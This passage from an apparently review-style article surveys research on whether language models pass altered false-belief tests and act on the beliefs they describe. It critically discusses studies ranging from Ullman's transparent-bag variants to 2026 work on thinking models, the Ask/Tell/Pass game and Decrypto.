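4. Seeing the popcorn counts for more than a label, so she believes that the bag is full of popcorn.

GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. It did better on a less direct question about the same story. When the text continued "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", it preferred "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported that GPT-3.5 failed this question too. He traced the discrepancy to an accidental double space before one of the sentences, which was enough to make "chocolate" the likelier answer.

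Pi and colleagues looked for the step that goes wrong by spelling out the steps one at a time in 14 stories of this kind. With two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right only 20% of the time, so it was not confused but strongly favoured the label. Its accuracy changed as follows when the researchers added or replaced a few words:

| What the story makes explicit | GPT-4's accuracy |
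|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

The extra length can't explain the improvement, because it takes as many words to say that someone recognises the label as to say that they recognise the contents. GPT-4 seems to have interpreted "transparent" correctly but failed at step 3, which is to infer that a person who sees the popcorn knows about it.

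This only partly excuses the failure, because working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind. Stating in the story that Sam recognises the contents nearly gives the answer away. GPT-4 could evidently use a fact about Sam's knowledge when given it, but was bad at deriving it from the scene. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% even with the most explicit wording, so it must have had other difficulties.

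Ullman also tested changes unrelated to transparency. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of at least 87% when Sam couldn't read, when a friend she trusted had told her what was in the bag, and when she had filled the bag and written the misleading label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 answered "basket" with 99% probability, although Mark had moved it himself. The wording may have contributed to the error, since the story says both men "don't know what happened in the room when they were away". A reader might wonder whether the cat has moved again, but would have no reason to expect Mark to think it is back in the basket.

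### Larger sets of altered stories

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) applied Ullman's alterations to all of Kosinski's stories. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner. On the original transfer stories, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly. It got none right when the containers were transparent, or when the object was *on* the containers instead of in them.

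An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 67% and 71% on the same two changes. Shapira and colleagues take such results as evidence that models rely on shallow cues, and the newer models' lower scores could mean that they default more strongly to the usual false-belief answer. But with two options and a small set of questions, 67% is not far from chance, so the older model may have scored higher only because it was guessing.

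GPT-4 sometimes departed from the familiar answer. It was right 83% of the time when someone had told the main character about the move, and 69% when the question concerned the person who had moved the object. As in Pi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 did better when the story put the relevant knowledge into words than when the character had to get it by looking. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this pattern might come from the training text. People seldom write about someone who sees where an object is and then looks for it there, because nothing surprising happens.

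Fixed sets of altered stories soon become public, and models can then train on them. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a program that produces new stories and searches for the ones a given model gets wrong. The program builds a story from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody something. It updates the facts and each character's beliefs after every action, so the right answers come from the program and not from a language model. Characters can also watch in secret or miss an event because they are distracted. At each stage of the search, the model under test answers questions about unfinished stories, and the program mostly extends the stories that cause more errors, three actions at a time.

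GPT-4o's average accuracy on the stories found in this way ranged from 9% to 77%, depending on which actions the stories included. The 9% is the lowest of 18 averages. The search picked stories because GPT-4o did badly on them, so low scores are expected. GPT-4o got 61% right on a random sample of the stories found for it, with second-order questions included.

The result still shows that such stories exist and that a program can find them. A human check confirmed the program's answers to 99 of 100 questions, so the stories are not merely ambiguous. Stories found for one model were also difficult for another. GPT-4o scored 68% on stories that the search had found for a Llama model and 74% on those for a Mixtral model, though it scored lower on stories found for GPT-4o itself.

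The failures may not have much to do with beliefs. On about half the questions, every character would give the same answer, so a model only has to keep track of the facts. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions on which the characters' beliefs differed. A model that loses track of where things are can't reliably track what people believe about them, but it may still understand that people can be wrong.

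Sclar and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on about 80,000 examples from their program. Its accuracy on ToMi, an older set of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories, rose from 68% to 95%. On FANToM, which uses long conversations, it stayed near zero, which they attribute to their training stories being short. The training worked best when the stories required theory of mind, but when the program combined actions at random, the characters' beliefs never diverged in at least 78% of the stories. Much ordinary text may likewise give a model little practice in telling one person's beliefs from another's.

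### People also fail some altered stories

Strachan and colleagues gave altered false-belief stories to 757 participants, one story each, to test critics' usual assumption that the alterations make no difference to people. The GPT models did as poorly as in earlier studies, but people also failed half of the alterations. The researchers couldn't tell whether people and models were following a familiar script or had overlooked a physical fact, such as that glass is transparent.

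This weakens the case against the models, but the other half of the alterations still count. Occasional human mistakes also can't explain a score of zero, unless people get that item wrong nearly every time. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. Many of Strachan and colleagues' participants would not meet that standard.

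Adults make mistakes even on ordinary stories. In an experiment where 613 people were also given one story each, average accuracy was 82.7%. The stories were short, each had two possible answers, and some described true beliefs.

### Results published in 2026

The studies published in 2026 cover models released up to late 2025. De Haan and colleagues tested Claude, GPT-5, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek R1 in thinking mode, and Claude in non-thinking mode too. All of them got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini lost marks on the second-order ones. They also made very few mistakes on strange stories. The Sally-Anne result is weak evidence by itself, because some models' written steps identified the task as a classic false-belief test.

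The altered stories are more informative. Ullman's wording had been public for years, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on the same changes. A correct answer with a correct explanation earned one mark, and a near miss or a mistake that the model later corrected earned half a mark. Four thinking models answered two questions for each change, so the maximum score for each change was eight.

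| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong answer, from Ullman | Thinking models' marks out of 8, from de Haan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled container is transparent | 95% | 7.5 |
| The character can't read | 98% | 6.5 |
| A trusted friend reveals the contents | 97% | 7.5 |
| The character wrote the false label | 87% | 7 |
| Somebody tells the character about the move | 97% | 8 |
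| The object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 1 |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0 |

The models had little trouble with most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 failed. They did much worse on the last two rows, which de Haan and colleagues call items 2A and 2B. Only GPT-5 earned anything on 2A, with half marks on both questions, and no model earned anything on 2B. The only other zero was for GPT-5's answer about which way a driver who can't read will turn at a signpost.

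#### The flower on the suitcase

In item 2B, Adu and Lin are in a room with a flower, a suitcase and a chest. Adu puts the flower on the chest and leaves. While he is gone, Lin moves it onto the suitcase and leaves too. Adu then returns to the room, and the story ends with "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." The model has to complete "Adu will look for the flower on the" and "Adu thinks the flower is on the".

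The intended answer is the suitcase, because the flower is on top of it, in plain view. All the models answered "chest". Claude wrote that this was a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look where he had left the flower. A familiar pattern may have overridden the details. De Haan and colleagues prefer the explanation that the change is trivial only to someone who pictures the scene. A model working from the words alone needs several more steps to infer that Adu would see the flower as he came in.

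The item may also be flawed. Ullman's version included the sentence "John looks around the room", which the new story omits. Adu has only just come in, and the last thing the reader learns is that he doesn't know what happened. A reader could reasonably answer that he still thinks the flower is on the chest. De Haan and colleagues tested only models on the new stories, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

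Ambiguity would not explain the failures in 2023, since GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer even when the story said that John looked around the room. It might explain the newer models' failures, which researchers could easily test by putting the missing sentence back and giving both versions to people and models. If the models then answered "suitcase", their reading of the original item was defensible. If they still answered "chest" and people did not, the failure would be real.

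The stories that the models got right contain a hint. In the new version of the mislabelled container story, the box is transparent, "so you can see what is inside", while the flower story leaves the reader to realise that the flower is visible. Pi and colleagues found the same difference with GPT-4, although newer models seem to need less help.

#### Does thinking add an ability?

De Haan and colleagues conclude that thinking mode makes models more robust but does not give them a new kind of theory-of-mind reasoning. Apart from 2A and 2B, Claude got all ten marks in thinking mode and seven in non-thinking mode. In one story, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, writes "nike shoes" on it and reads the label. Non-thinking Claude answered that Jake believes there are shoes inside. When asked "Why?", it changed its answer and explained that Jake had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues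 infer that the model could already solve the problem but didn't reliably find the solution, and that thinking first makes it more likely to do so.

That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The difference is three marks on ten questions, with a single story for each alteration. Asking "Why?" can also hint that something was wrong with the answer. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the size of the effect, and that Claude with thinking turned off is not the same as the model before its reasoning training.

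They also reproduce scores that Kim and colleagues published in 2025, and some of these support their reading. In one part of FANToM, a model has to answer every question about a conversation correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview, a thinking model, managed this 44% of the time and GPT-4o 11%. Other scores are harder to reconcile with greater robustness. On a paraphrased version of ToMi, OpenAI's o3-mini changed as follows when it spent more effort on thinking:

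| Thinking effort | False-belief questions correct | True-belief questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% |

More thinking barely improved o3-mini's overall score, because the model got better at spotting mistaken characters but worse at recognising the ones who were right. This would happen if it increasingly treated characters as wrong, and a test with only false-belief questions would have shown only the improvement. o1 did not show the same trade-off. With more thinking, its accuracy rose from 37% to 49% on true beliefs and stayed at about 97% on false ones. But both models did far worse on true beliefs than GPT-4o, a non-thinking model, which answered 80.5% of true-belief questions correctly but only 38.5% of false-belief questions.

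#### Small open models

The human average of 82.7% comes from *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which also tested a large sample of models that anyone can download. The study used 12 short stories in 16 versions each. In some versions the main character is present when somebody moves an object, and in others he is away. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the object's old and new locations, and counted the model as sensitive to the character's knowledge if his presence reliably shifted those probabilities.

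This was true of 14 of the 41 models. Average accuracy was 56.4%, barely better than guessing, and the best model reached 74.5%. All these models are small. The best has 13 billion parameters and the largest about 32 billion, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. They also completed the sentence without first writing out any steps. The results are therefore weak evidence about leading models and more useful for showing what affects performance. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but neither the amount of training text nor training to follow instructions had a clear effect of its own.

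Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the final sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". We often use "thinks" when we suspect that someone is wrong, so a learner could pick up this bias from patterns in language. The wording shifted people's answers about as much as it shifted the models', but John's presence or absence affected people more than it affected any of the models. The patterns these models had learned from language therefore did not make them as sensitive as people to what John knows.

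#### Beyond false beliefs

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the 2026 studies and has the least to do with false beliefs. It adapted 46 kinds of psychological task into more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, which 22 models had to answer with a single letter. The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got over 80% right, while early models such as Llama 2 got about half. On tasks that earlier benchmarks had already used, scores on most questions were close to the maximum, so those questions could no longer separate good models from better ones.

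The models did worst on perception tasks, which require working out what another person can see. Their median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Human annotators agreed with one another on all of these questions. Among the other tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 96% on recognising hidden emotions but only 62% on judging whether someone knows about a thing based on whether they have seen it. Children learn the second skill much earlier than the first. Tong and colleagues take this reversed order as a sign that models simulate theory of mind by matching patterns in text.

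The order alone doesn't establish that. Novels describe emotions at length and rarely explain who has a clear view of the table, so a model that learned a real ability from text might well learn it in a different order from a child. But the low perception scores do fit the failures with transparent bags and flowers on suitcases, because in each case the model has to work out what somebody sees from the layout of a scene.

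GPT-5.1 generated most of the benchmark's scenes, and the researchers revised or discarded questions when its answers differed from the annotators', which may have made the test easier for it. One task, about imagining another person's view, builds all its questions from five templates by changing the nouns, so a model that misreads one template will get many of them wrong. The models also had to answer immediately, so their perception scores may reflect non-thinking mode more than what they could work out step by step.

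## Whether models act on the beliefs they can describe

Someone who understands that Sally is wrong about where the chocolate is can predict where she will look, and can also warn her or take the chocolate while she searches the basket. False-belief tests measure only the prediction, on the assumption that anyone who can make it can also act on it. That assumption is usually safe for people but often wrong for language models, although the gap between predicting and acting depends heavily on the model and on whether it reasons before answering. In some experiments, the model also got Sally's belief wrong, so it had no correct prediction to act on.

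### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference the "knowing-doing gap".

Riemer and colleagues tested whether models act on the beliefs they can describe by having them play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best reply is paper, which earns 1 point per round. A player's *regret* is how far its score falls short of the best play. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 point per round. The researchers also had each model predict the partner's moves, and they ran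 a simple program that counted past moves and tried out its options.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 63.7% | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted almost every move and still played about as badly as someone choosing at random. Its regret would have been about 0.05 if it had picked the best reply to its own predictions. Choosing at random, with equal odds for each of the three moves, is the textbook strategy for this game because no opponent can exploit it, but it ignores what a player has learned about an opponent who never changes. Even when the researchers told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to play, its regret was 0.24, three times that of the counting program.

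The high prediction scores, however, are weak evidence that the model understood its partner, because the researchers obtained them by having it continue a record of the game in which the same word had already appeared dozens of times. When they put the prediction to Mixtral as a question instead, its accuracy fell from 97% to 60%. It fell to 34%, which is chance, when the model also had to reason step by step. A model can continue a run of "rock, rock, rock" without representing the partner as someone with a plan, so the experiment may show a gap between completing text and choosing moves more than a gap between understanding the partner and using that understanding.

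By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which developers had trained to reason, played slightly better than the counting program but predicted poorly. It also did badly, with a regret of 0.91, against a partner whose moves depended on its own earlier ones. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither ability implies the other, and that benchmarks that measure only prediction are a poor guide to how a model will treat the people it works with.

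### From what Mary knows to what Mary does

A repeated move is a thin sort of mental state. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for the same gap in everyday stories, and without asking the model to play anything. In one of their 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

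- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes, since she couldn't have known.)

Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human annotators judged valid. The researchers tested 21 models, and the scores for five of them show the pattern. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

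| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must usually be judging Mary by the facts of the story, in which buying mouldy chips is a bad idea, instead of by what she knows. Its written steps on another story show how this happens. Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her. Without considering that he doesn't know about the snake, GPT-4o reasoned that helping to carry the toolbox would put him at risk of a bite, and concluded that he would keep his distance and call animal control.

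Reminding a model of its own answer to the awareness question helped much more than telling it to think step by step. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. This suggests that the model could draw the right conclusion from Mary's ignorance but didn't take it into account unless the prompt raised it. Llama 3.1 405B still judged only 26% of actions correctly with the same reminder.

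The comparison is flawed because the main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" to the awareness question would get full marks. Llama 3.2 1B scored 92% on that question, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62%, and a real ability would be unlikely to shrink as the model grew. Some of the high scores in the first column may therefore come from a tendency to answer "no". The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous, since people sometimes use it to mean "a good idea, given the facts". But the behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity, and Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did.

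### The Ask, Tell and Pass game

In both kinds of test so far, the experimenters infer what a model can do from separate questions or from a game that has little to do with beliefs. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, put the model inside a false-belief story and made it act. The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. Players who are in the room see everything that happens there. Players outside it learn only who enters and leaves. At the end of the story, the game master announces which player will have to name the contents of a container, and the model chooses one of three actions:

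- *Ask* another player what is in a container, which costs its team half a point.
- *Tell* another player what is in a container, which also costs half a point.
- *Pass*, which is free.

A correct answer then earns 1 point for the team of the player who gives it. In one scenario, all four players are in the room. B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. The game master will ask B what is in the bag. The model can find the best action as follows:

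1. B saw the apple go into the bag and missed what came next, so B believes the bag holds an apple.
2. The bag holds a ball, so B will answer wrongly and earn nothing if the model passes.
3. If the model tells B about the ball, B earns 1 point and the team keeps half a point after the cost.
4. Asking costs half a point and doesn't help B. The model should therefore tell B that the bag holds a ball.

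If B had stayed in the room, he would have seen the ball himself. Passing would then earn a full point and telling him only half, so the model should pass. A model that always tells its teammate the answer loses half a point whenever the teammate already knows it.

Ackerman built 26 scenarios covering four tasks, arranged so that a player who always chose the same plausible action would score 50%. The tasks test whether the player can tell when it lacks knowledge, when its teammate lacks knowledge, whether the teammate's belief is true or false, and whether a player who needs information is a friend or an opponent. He tested 28 models released since May 2024, giving each model every scenario ten times with different objects and containers. He also recruited ten people through online groups about AI alignment, who played each scenario once. They were probably better than average at following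 rules, and Ackerman uses their high scores only to check that the game is clear.

#### Results with and without thinking

In non-thinking mode, most of the older models did no better than chance on any task. But GPT-4o was right 90% of the time about its teammate's knowledge, so Ackerman's statement that all models from before mid-2025 failed everything is too strong. Newer models did better on questions about others, but unevenly. GPT-5.2 scored 98% at telling true beliefs from false ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 60%. No model did notably better than chance on the task about its own knowledge, and the newest models did no better than the oldest.

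With thinking mode on, the best models were almost perfect on all four tasks, and several recent ones matched people even when the task concerned the models' own knowledge. Models improved most at withholding information that nobody needed. In one story, B watches C put an orange in the bag and then leaves, and nothing changes afterwards. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 paid to tell B about the orange. With thinking, it passed because B had already seen the orange. Thinking models were also more likely to lie to opponents, although the latest versions from the leading companies did so less than their predecessors.

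#### What the two controls rule out

A model might fail because it can't work out who knows what, or because it can't turn that knowledge into the right move. To separate these causes, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and kept the rules and payoffs the same. In another control, he kept the story but replaced the choice of action with a question that could be answered in one word, such as "What does B believe the bag contains?" or "Do you know for certain what the bag currently contains?" He ran both controls on the more capable non-thinking models. The averages below cover seven models for the actions and six for the questions.

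| Task | Action, from the story | Action, from listed beliefs | One-word answer, from the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| True or false belief | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% | Not asked |

These models' accuracy rose on every task when they were given a list of the beliefs, so they hadn't failed because they misunderstood the rules or couldn't connect a belief to an action. The list didn't consistently help six of the seven weakest models that Ackerman gave it to, so it didn't simply give the answers away.

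The 99.7% for the classic Sally-Anne question and the 64.3% for actions cover different stories, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of the gap between saying and doing. Ackerman scored the question only on stories where the teammate was wrong. In those stories the right action is to tell, which non-thinking models tend to do anyway. They lost most of their points when the teammate's belief was true and they should have passed. On the teammate's knowledge, where questions and actions cover the same mixture of stories, the gap is only about six percentage points. A model may be able to say exactly what its teammate believes in the true-belief stories and still waste half a point, but the published figures do not establish this.

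The result for the models' own knowledge is different, because their one-word answers were nearly as bad as their actions. When C has put an apple in the box and the player has left the room with others still inside, the player can't be sure that the apple is still there. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50% to 53%, which is chance, when asked whether they knew for certain. These models failed to recognise their ignorance, rather than recognising it and failing to act on it.

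The payoffs are another reason the one-word question matters. Suppose the player thinks the apple is still in the box with probability *p*. Passing and answering "apple" earns *p* points on average, while asking the teammate earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Ackerman counts asking as correct, but it is the better choice only if *p* is below one half. A player who knows the apple might have moved, but thinks it probably hasn't, should pass. Ackerman chose the point values arbitrarily, so the actions alone can't show that a model is unaware of its ignorance. The question "Do you know for certain?" is better evidence because it doesn't involve points. Two models scored noticeably higher on the question than on their actions: Gemini 3 Flash (78% against 50%) and DeepSeek V3.1 (74% against 60%).

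Ackerman concludes that non-thinking models have a specific weakness in modelling themselves. That may be right, but his tasks also differ in what the story describes. It includes events that a teammate misses but leaves out events that the player misses, because the player wasn't there to see them. The model has to realise that things may have happened that nobody mentioned, and this might be just as hard if the question were about somebody else. Stories in which the player and the teammate both leave early, followed by a question about what the teammate knows for certain, would separate the two explanations. The listed-beliefs control can't do so, because for this task the list included the sentence "Things can happen while you are out of the room", which is what the model had failed to realise.

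#### Adding events and adding changes of belief

Ackerman also made the stories more complex in two ways. Some had more events but no more changes in what anybody knew. This had little effect on non-thinking models, so their errors were not due to the length of the stories or the number of events. Others had the same number of events but more changes of belief, and accuracy fell on these. For example, an object moves while the teammate is outside, which makes his belief false, and then moves back, which makes it true again.

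A model that gives a fixed response to anything resembling a false-belief story should not be affected by how often a belief changes. The drop is therefore some evidence that the models that succeeded were tracking beliefs. The evidence is limited because moving an object back and forth also makes its location harder to track, and difficulty tracking where things are had already caused many of GPT-4o's errors in Sclar and colleagues' computer-generated stories.

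### Do such games test instruction-following instead?

A game has rules, prices and a required format for answers. A model can lose points by mishandling any of these, so a critic may say that the score reflects how well it follows instructions. Ackerman replies that people and thinking models succeeded under the same instructions, and that capable non-thinking models succeeded once they had the list of beliefs. This is convincing for the capable models but not for most of the weaker ones. Those models answered a simple comprehension question about the list almost perfectly, yet still chose the wrong actions, so their low scores in the full game are weak evidence about whether they can track beliefs.

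His reply also doesn't account for habit. Developers train models to be helpful, and a helpful assistant volunteers information. A model may therefore tell a teammate something out of habit, even when it correctly judges that the teammate already knows it. The result is the same for someone who wants to rely on the model in a team, but it would be a mistake to call this a deficit in theory of mind.

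Models can also fail to act on information they have when a task involves no other minds. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and moved in that direction anyway. They also estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the model's own apparent beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.47 to 0.27 when the model could reason first. The 0.47 figure is unreliable because, without reasoning, the method used to infer what the model valued predicted only 29% of its moves, compared with 25% by chance. The three blocked moves still suggest that a model which describes a belief and then ignores it may have a general problem with using what it knows.

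#### The same task as a question and as a plan

The cleanest way to see what difference acting makes is to give a model the same problem as a question and as a task to carry out. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, did this by reversing Sclar and colleagues' story generator. The model gets a list of beliefs to bring about, such as Liam thinking Ava is in the break room when she isn't. It then sends characters in and out of rooms and moves objects until the beliefs hold. In the question version, the model reads a story that produces the same beliefs and answers a question about each one.

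Three of the six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did much worse at acting than at answering questions. When the goals included false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of succeeding by acting were about an eighth of its odds on the questions. The gap was much smaller for two older Claude Haiku models, which had the lowest scores, and GPT-5 did about equally well on both. GPT-5 completed around 80% of the acting tasks overall and was the only model to beat the human participants, even though Slater and colleagues had screened out people who failed two easy practice tasks. GPT-5's results varied more than people's when the setting changed, for example from a hotel to a military base.

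This is the best evidence against a general claim that language models can describe beliefs but not use them. It also helps to explain the other models' failures. A model can answer the questions one by one, but when acting it has to achieve all the goals at once, and a move that produces one belief may undermine another. Acting therefore tests planning as much as theory of mind. Models that work with images face other demands as well. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 of them and found that instructing them to reason at a particular order of belief did not reliably change what they did. Most of them failed to produce a coherent nonverbal signal, which they had to do before a partner could interpret it.

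#### Decrypto

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, tried to remove such demands by using a game that requires only word associations. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice receives a code of three digits that refer to keywords by position. For the code 2-3-4, she might give the hints "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, each try to work out the code from the hints, but Eve doesn't know the keywords. Everyone learns the code at the end of the turn, so Eve gradually learns what kind of hint goes with each digit. Alice needs hints that are clear to Bob and obscure to Eve, so she has to think about what each of them knows.

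Lupu and colleagues asked models playing as Alice to predict Eve's guess after giving their hints. Eve guessed the code correctly on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would do so on nearly every turn, including the first, when she has no basis for choosing among the 24 possible codes. Reminding the models that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference, and they still answered as if she could see what they saw. They also failed to act on their own prediction by changing their hints, as an Alice who expects Eve to guess the code should.

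The researchers also adapted a test in which a child finds pencils in a box of Smarties and has to say what another child would expect to find in it. In their version, they revealed the keywords to Eve and asked what she had thought the words were beforehand, or what a second eavesdropper would think. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, did slightly better than two newer reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. Lupu and colleagues find this surprising, and it counts against the idea that theory of mind improves automatically with other abilities.

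But the comparison depends on a single older model, and partly on the scoring method. Llama predicted Eve's actual guess less accurately than the other models did. If Eve finds the code 52% of the time, an Alice who always predicts success will be right about 52% of the time without considering Eve at all. Llama estimated Eve's success rate more sensibly, but this did not help it predict exactly which wrong guesses she would make.

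A summary accompanying the 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares the models' gaps to those of children under five. That comparison seems too harsh for the Smarties test. Most models did well when any answer other than the real keywords counted as correct, which is close to what the children have to do. They scored 10% or less only when they had to reproduce their own earlier guess exactly. The researchers asked that question in a separate conversation, so the models could not look up the guess, whereas a child can remember what she said.

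Instruction-following is less likely to confound results in Decrypto than in most games. Even a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, grasped the rules, and results changed little across 625 variants of the prompt. The study tested models from early 2025 or before, so it would be worth repeating with newer models that do better at Ackerman's game.

### One theory or many separate answers

If a model had a single account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, it would use the same account whether it described a belief, predicted an action or chose one. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested for such an account directly. This is the strongest of the three meanings of "has theory of mind" that Hu and colleagues distinguish, and Muchovej and colleagues don't require the account to resemble the human one. They require three things of it:

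- *Coherence*: it combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way to predict what someone will do.
- *Abstractness*: it gives matching answers in situations that differ only on the surface.
- *Consistency*: it works in both directions, so that the beliefs and desires it infers from an action would lead it to predict that action.

The researchers built two small worlds. In one, Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong. The walk to the basket is worth it only if he believes the box holds nothing but a fruit he dislikes; otherwise he should open the box. In the other world, he is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Film genres replace the fruit, and waiting replaces walking. Every situation in one world has an exact counterpart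 in the other, and the researchers went through all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents.

GPT-4o passed the test of coherence. In both worlds, its predictions agreed better with a model of human reasoning that used beliefs, desires and costs than with simpler versions that left out one of the three. It failed the test of abstractness, because the probabilities it gave to Jason's actions in one world correlated at only 0.48 with those in the other. When it had to infer mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires. It also failed the test of consistency, since the mental states it inferred from an action often did not lead it to predict that action.

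When most answers are the same, small differences in confidence can lower a correlation. Here the nearer option is the right prediction in 85% of cases, so the figure of 0.48 doesn't mean that GPT-4o changed its prediction in half of them. The two worlds are also equivalent only if one treats an 85-minute wait like a walk across a room. Someone with a good theory of mind might think that Jason would walk 50 steps for an apple but wouldn't wait 85 minutes for a romance. The failure of consistency is harder to explain this way, because it occurred within each world.

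Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expect other models to do similarly but did not test any. GPT-4o answers without reasoning first, and the models that succeeded in the experiments by Ackerman and by Slater and colleagues are much newer. Somebody should repeat the test on current models, with and without reasoning, before anyone applies the paper's title to language models in general.

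#### Asking for the beliefs themselves

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that answers correctly can describe the beliefs its answer depends on, rather than whether it uses a belief it has described. The model reads a story and lists what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In a separate task, it labels beliefs from a ready-made list, for example as true or false, or as private or shared.

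Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the best lists of beliefs, scoring 62 out of 100 on a measure that penalises missing and wrong beliefs. It answered 81% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on labelling, at 86%, and the models had particular trouble saying who had access to which information. They were better at extracting the facts of a story than at working out which character knew them. Some answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while he was absent.

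Models that were better at listing beliefs weren't consistently better at answering questions either. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs and last of nine at answering questions. So a correct answer is weak evidence that a model has represented everybody's beliefs correctly, and a correct description of those beliefs is weak evidence that it will act well.

The lists scored low partly because the marking was strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the reference lists, and its lists scored only 73 against those that human annotators wrote for a small sample. Bawatneh and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge which beliefs matched, and when they used a Llama model instead, the scores rose by 14 to 19 points. The order of the models stayed much the same, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any estimate of the share of beliefs a model gets right.

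## How models compute the answer to a false-belief question

A model could reach the answer "Sally will look in the basket" in at least three ways. It may have memorised how such stories end. It may have machinery for reasoning about minds in particular. Or it may have a general way of tracking what has changed, with nothing specific to minds, and treat Sally's belief as an outdated record, like an old photograph of the room that shows the chocolate in the basket.

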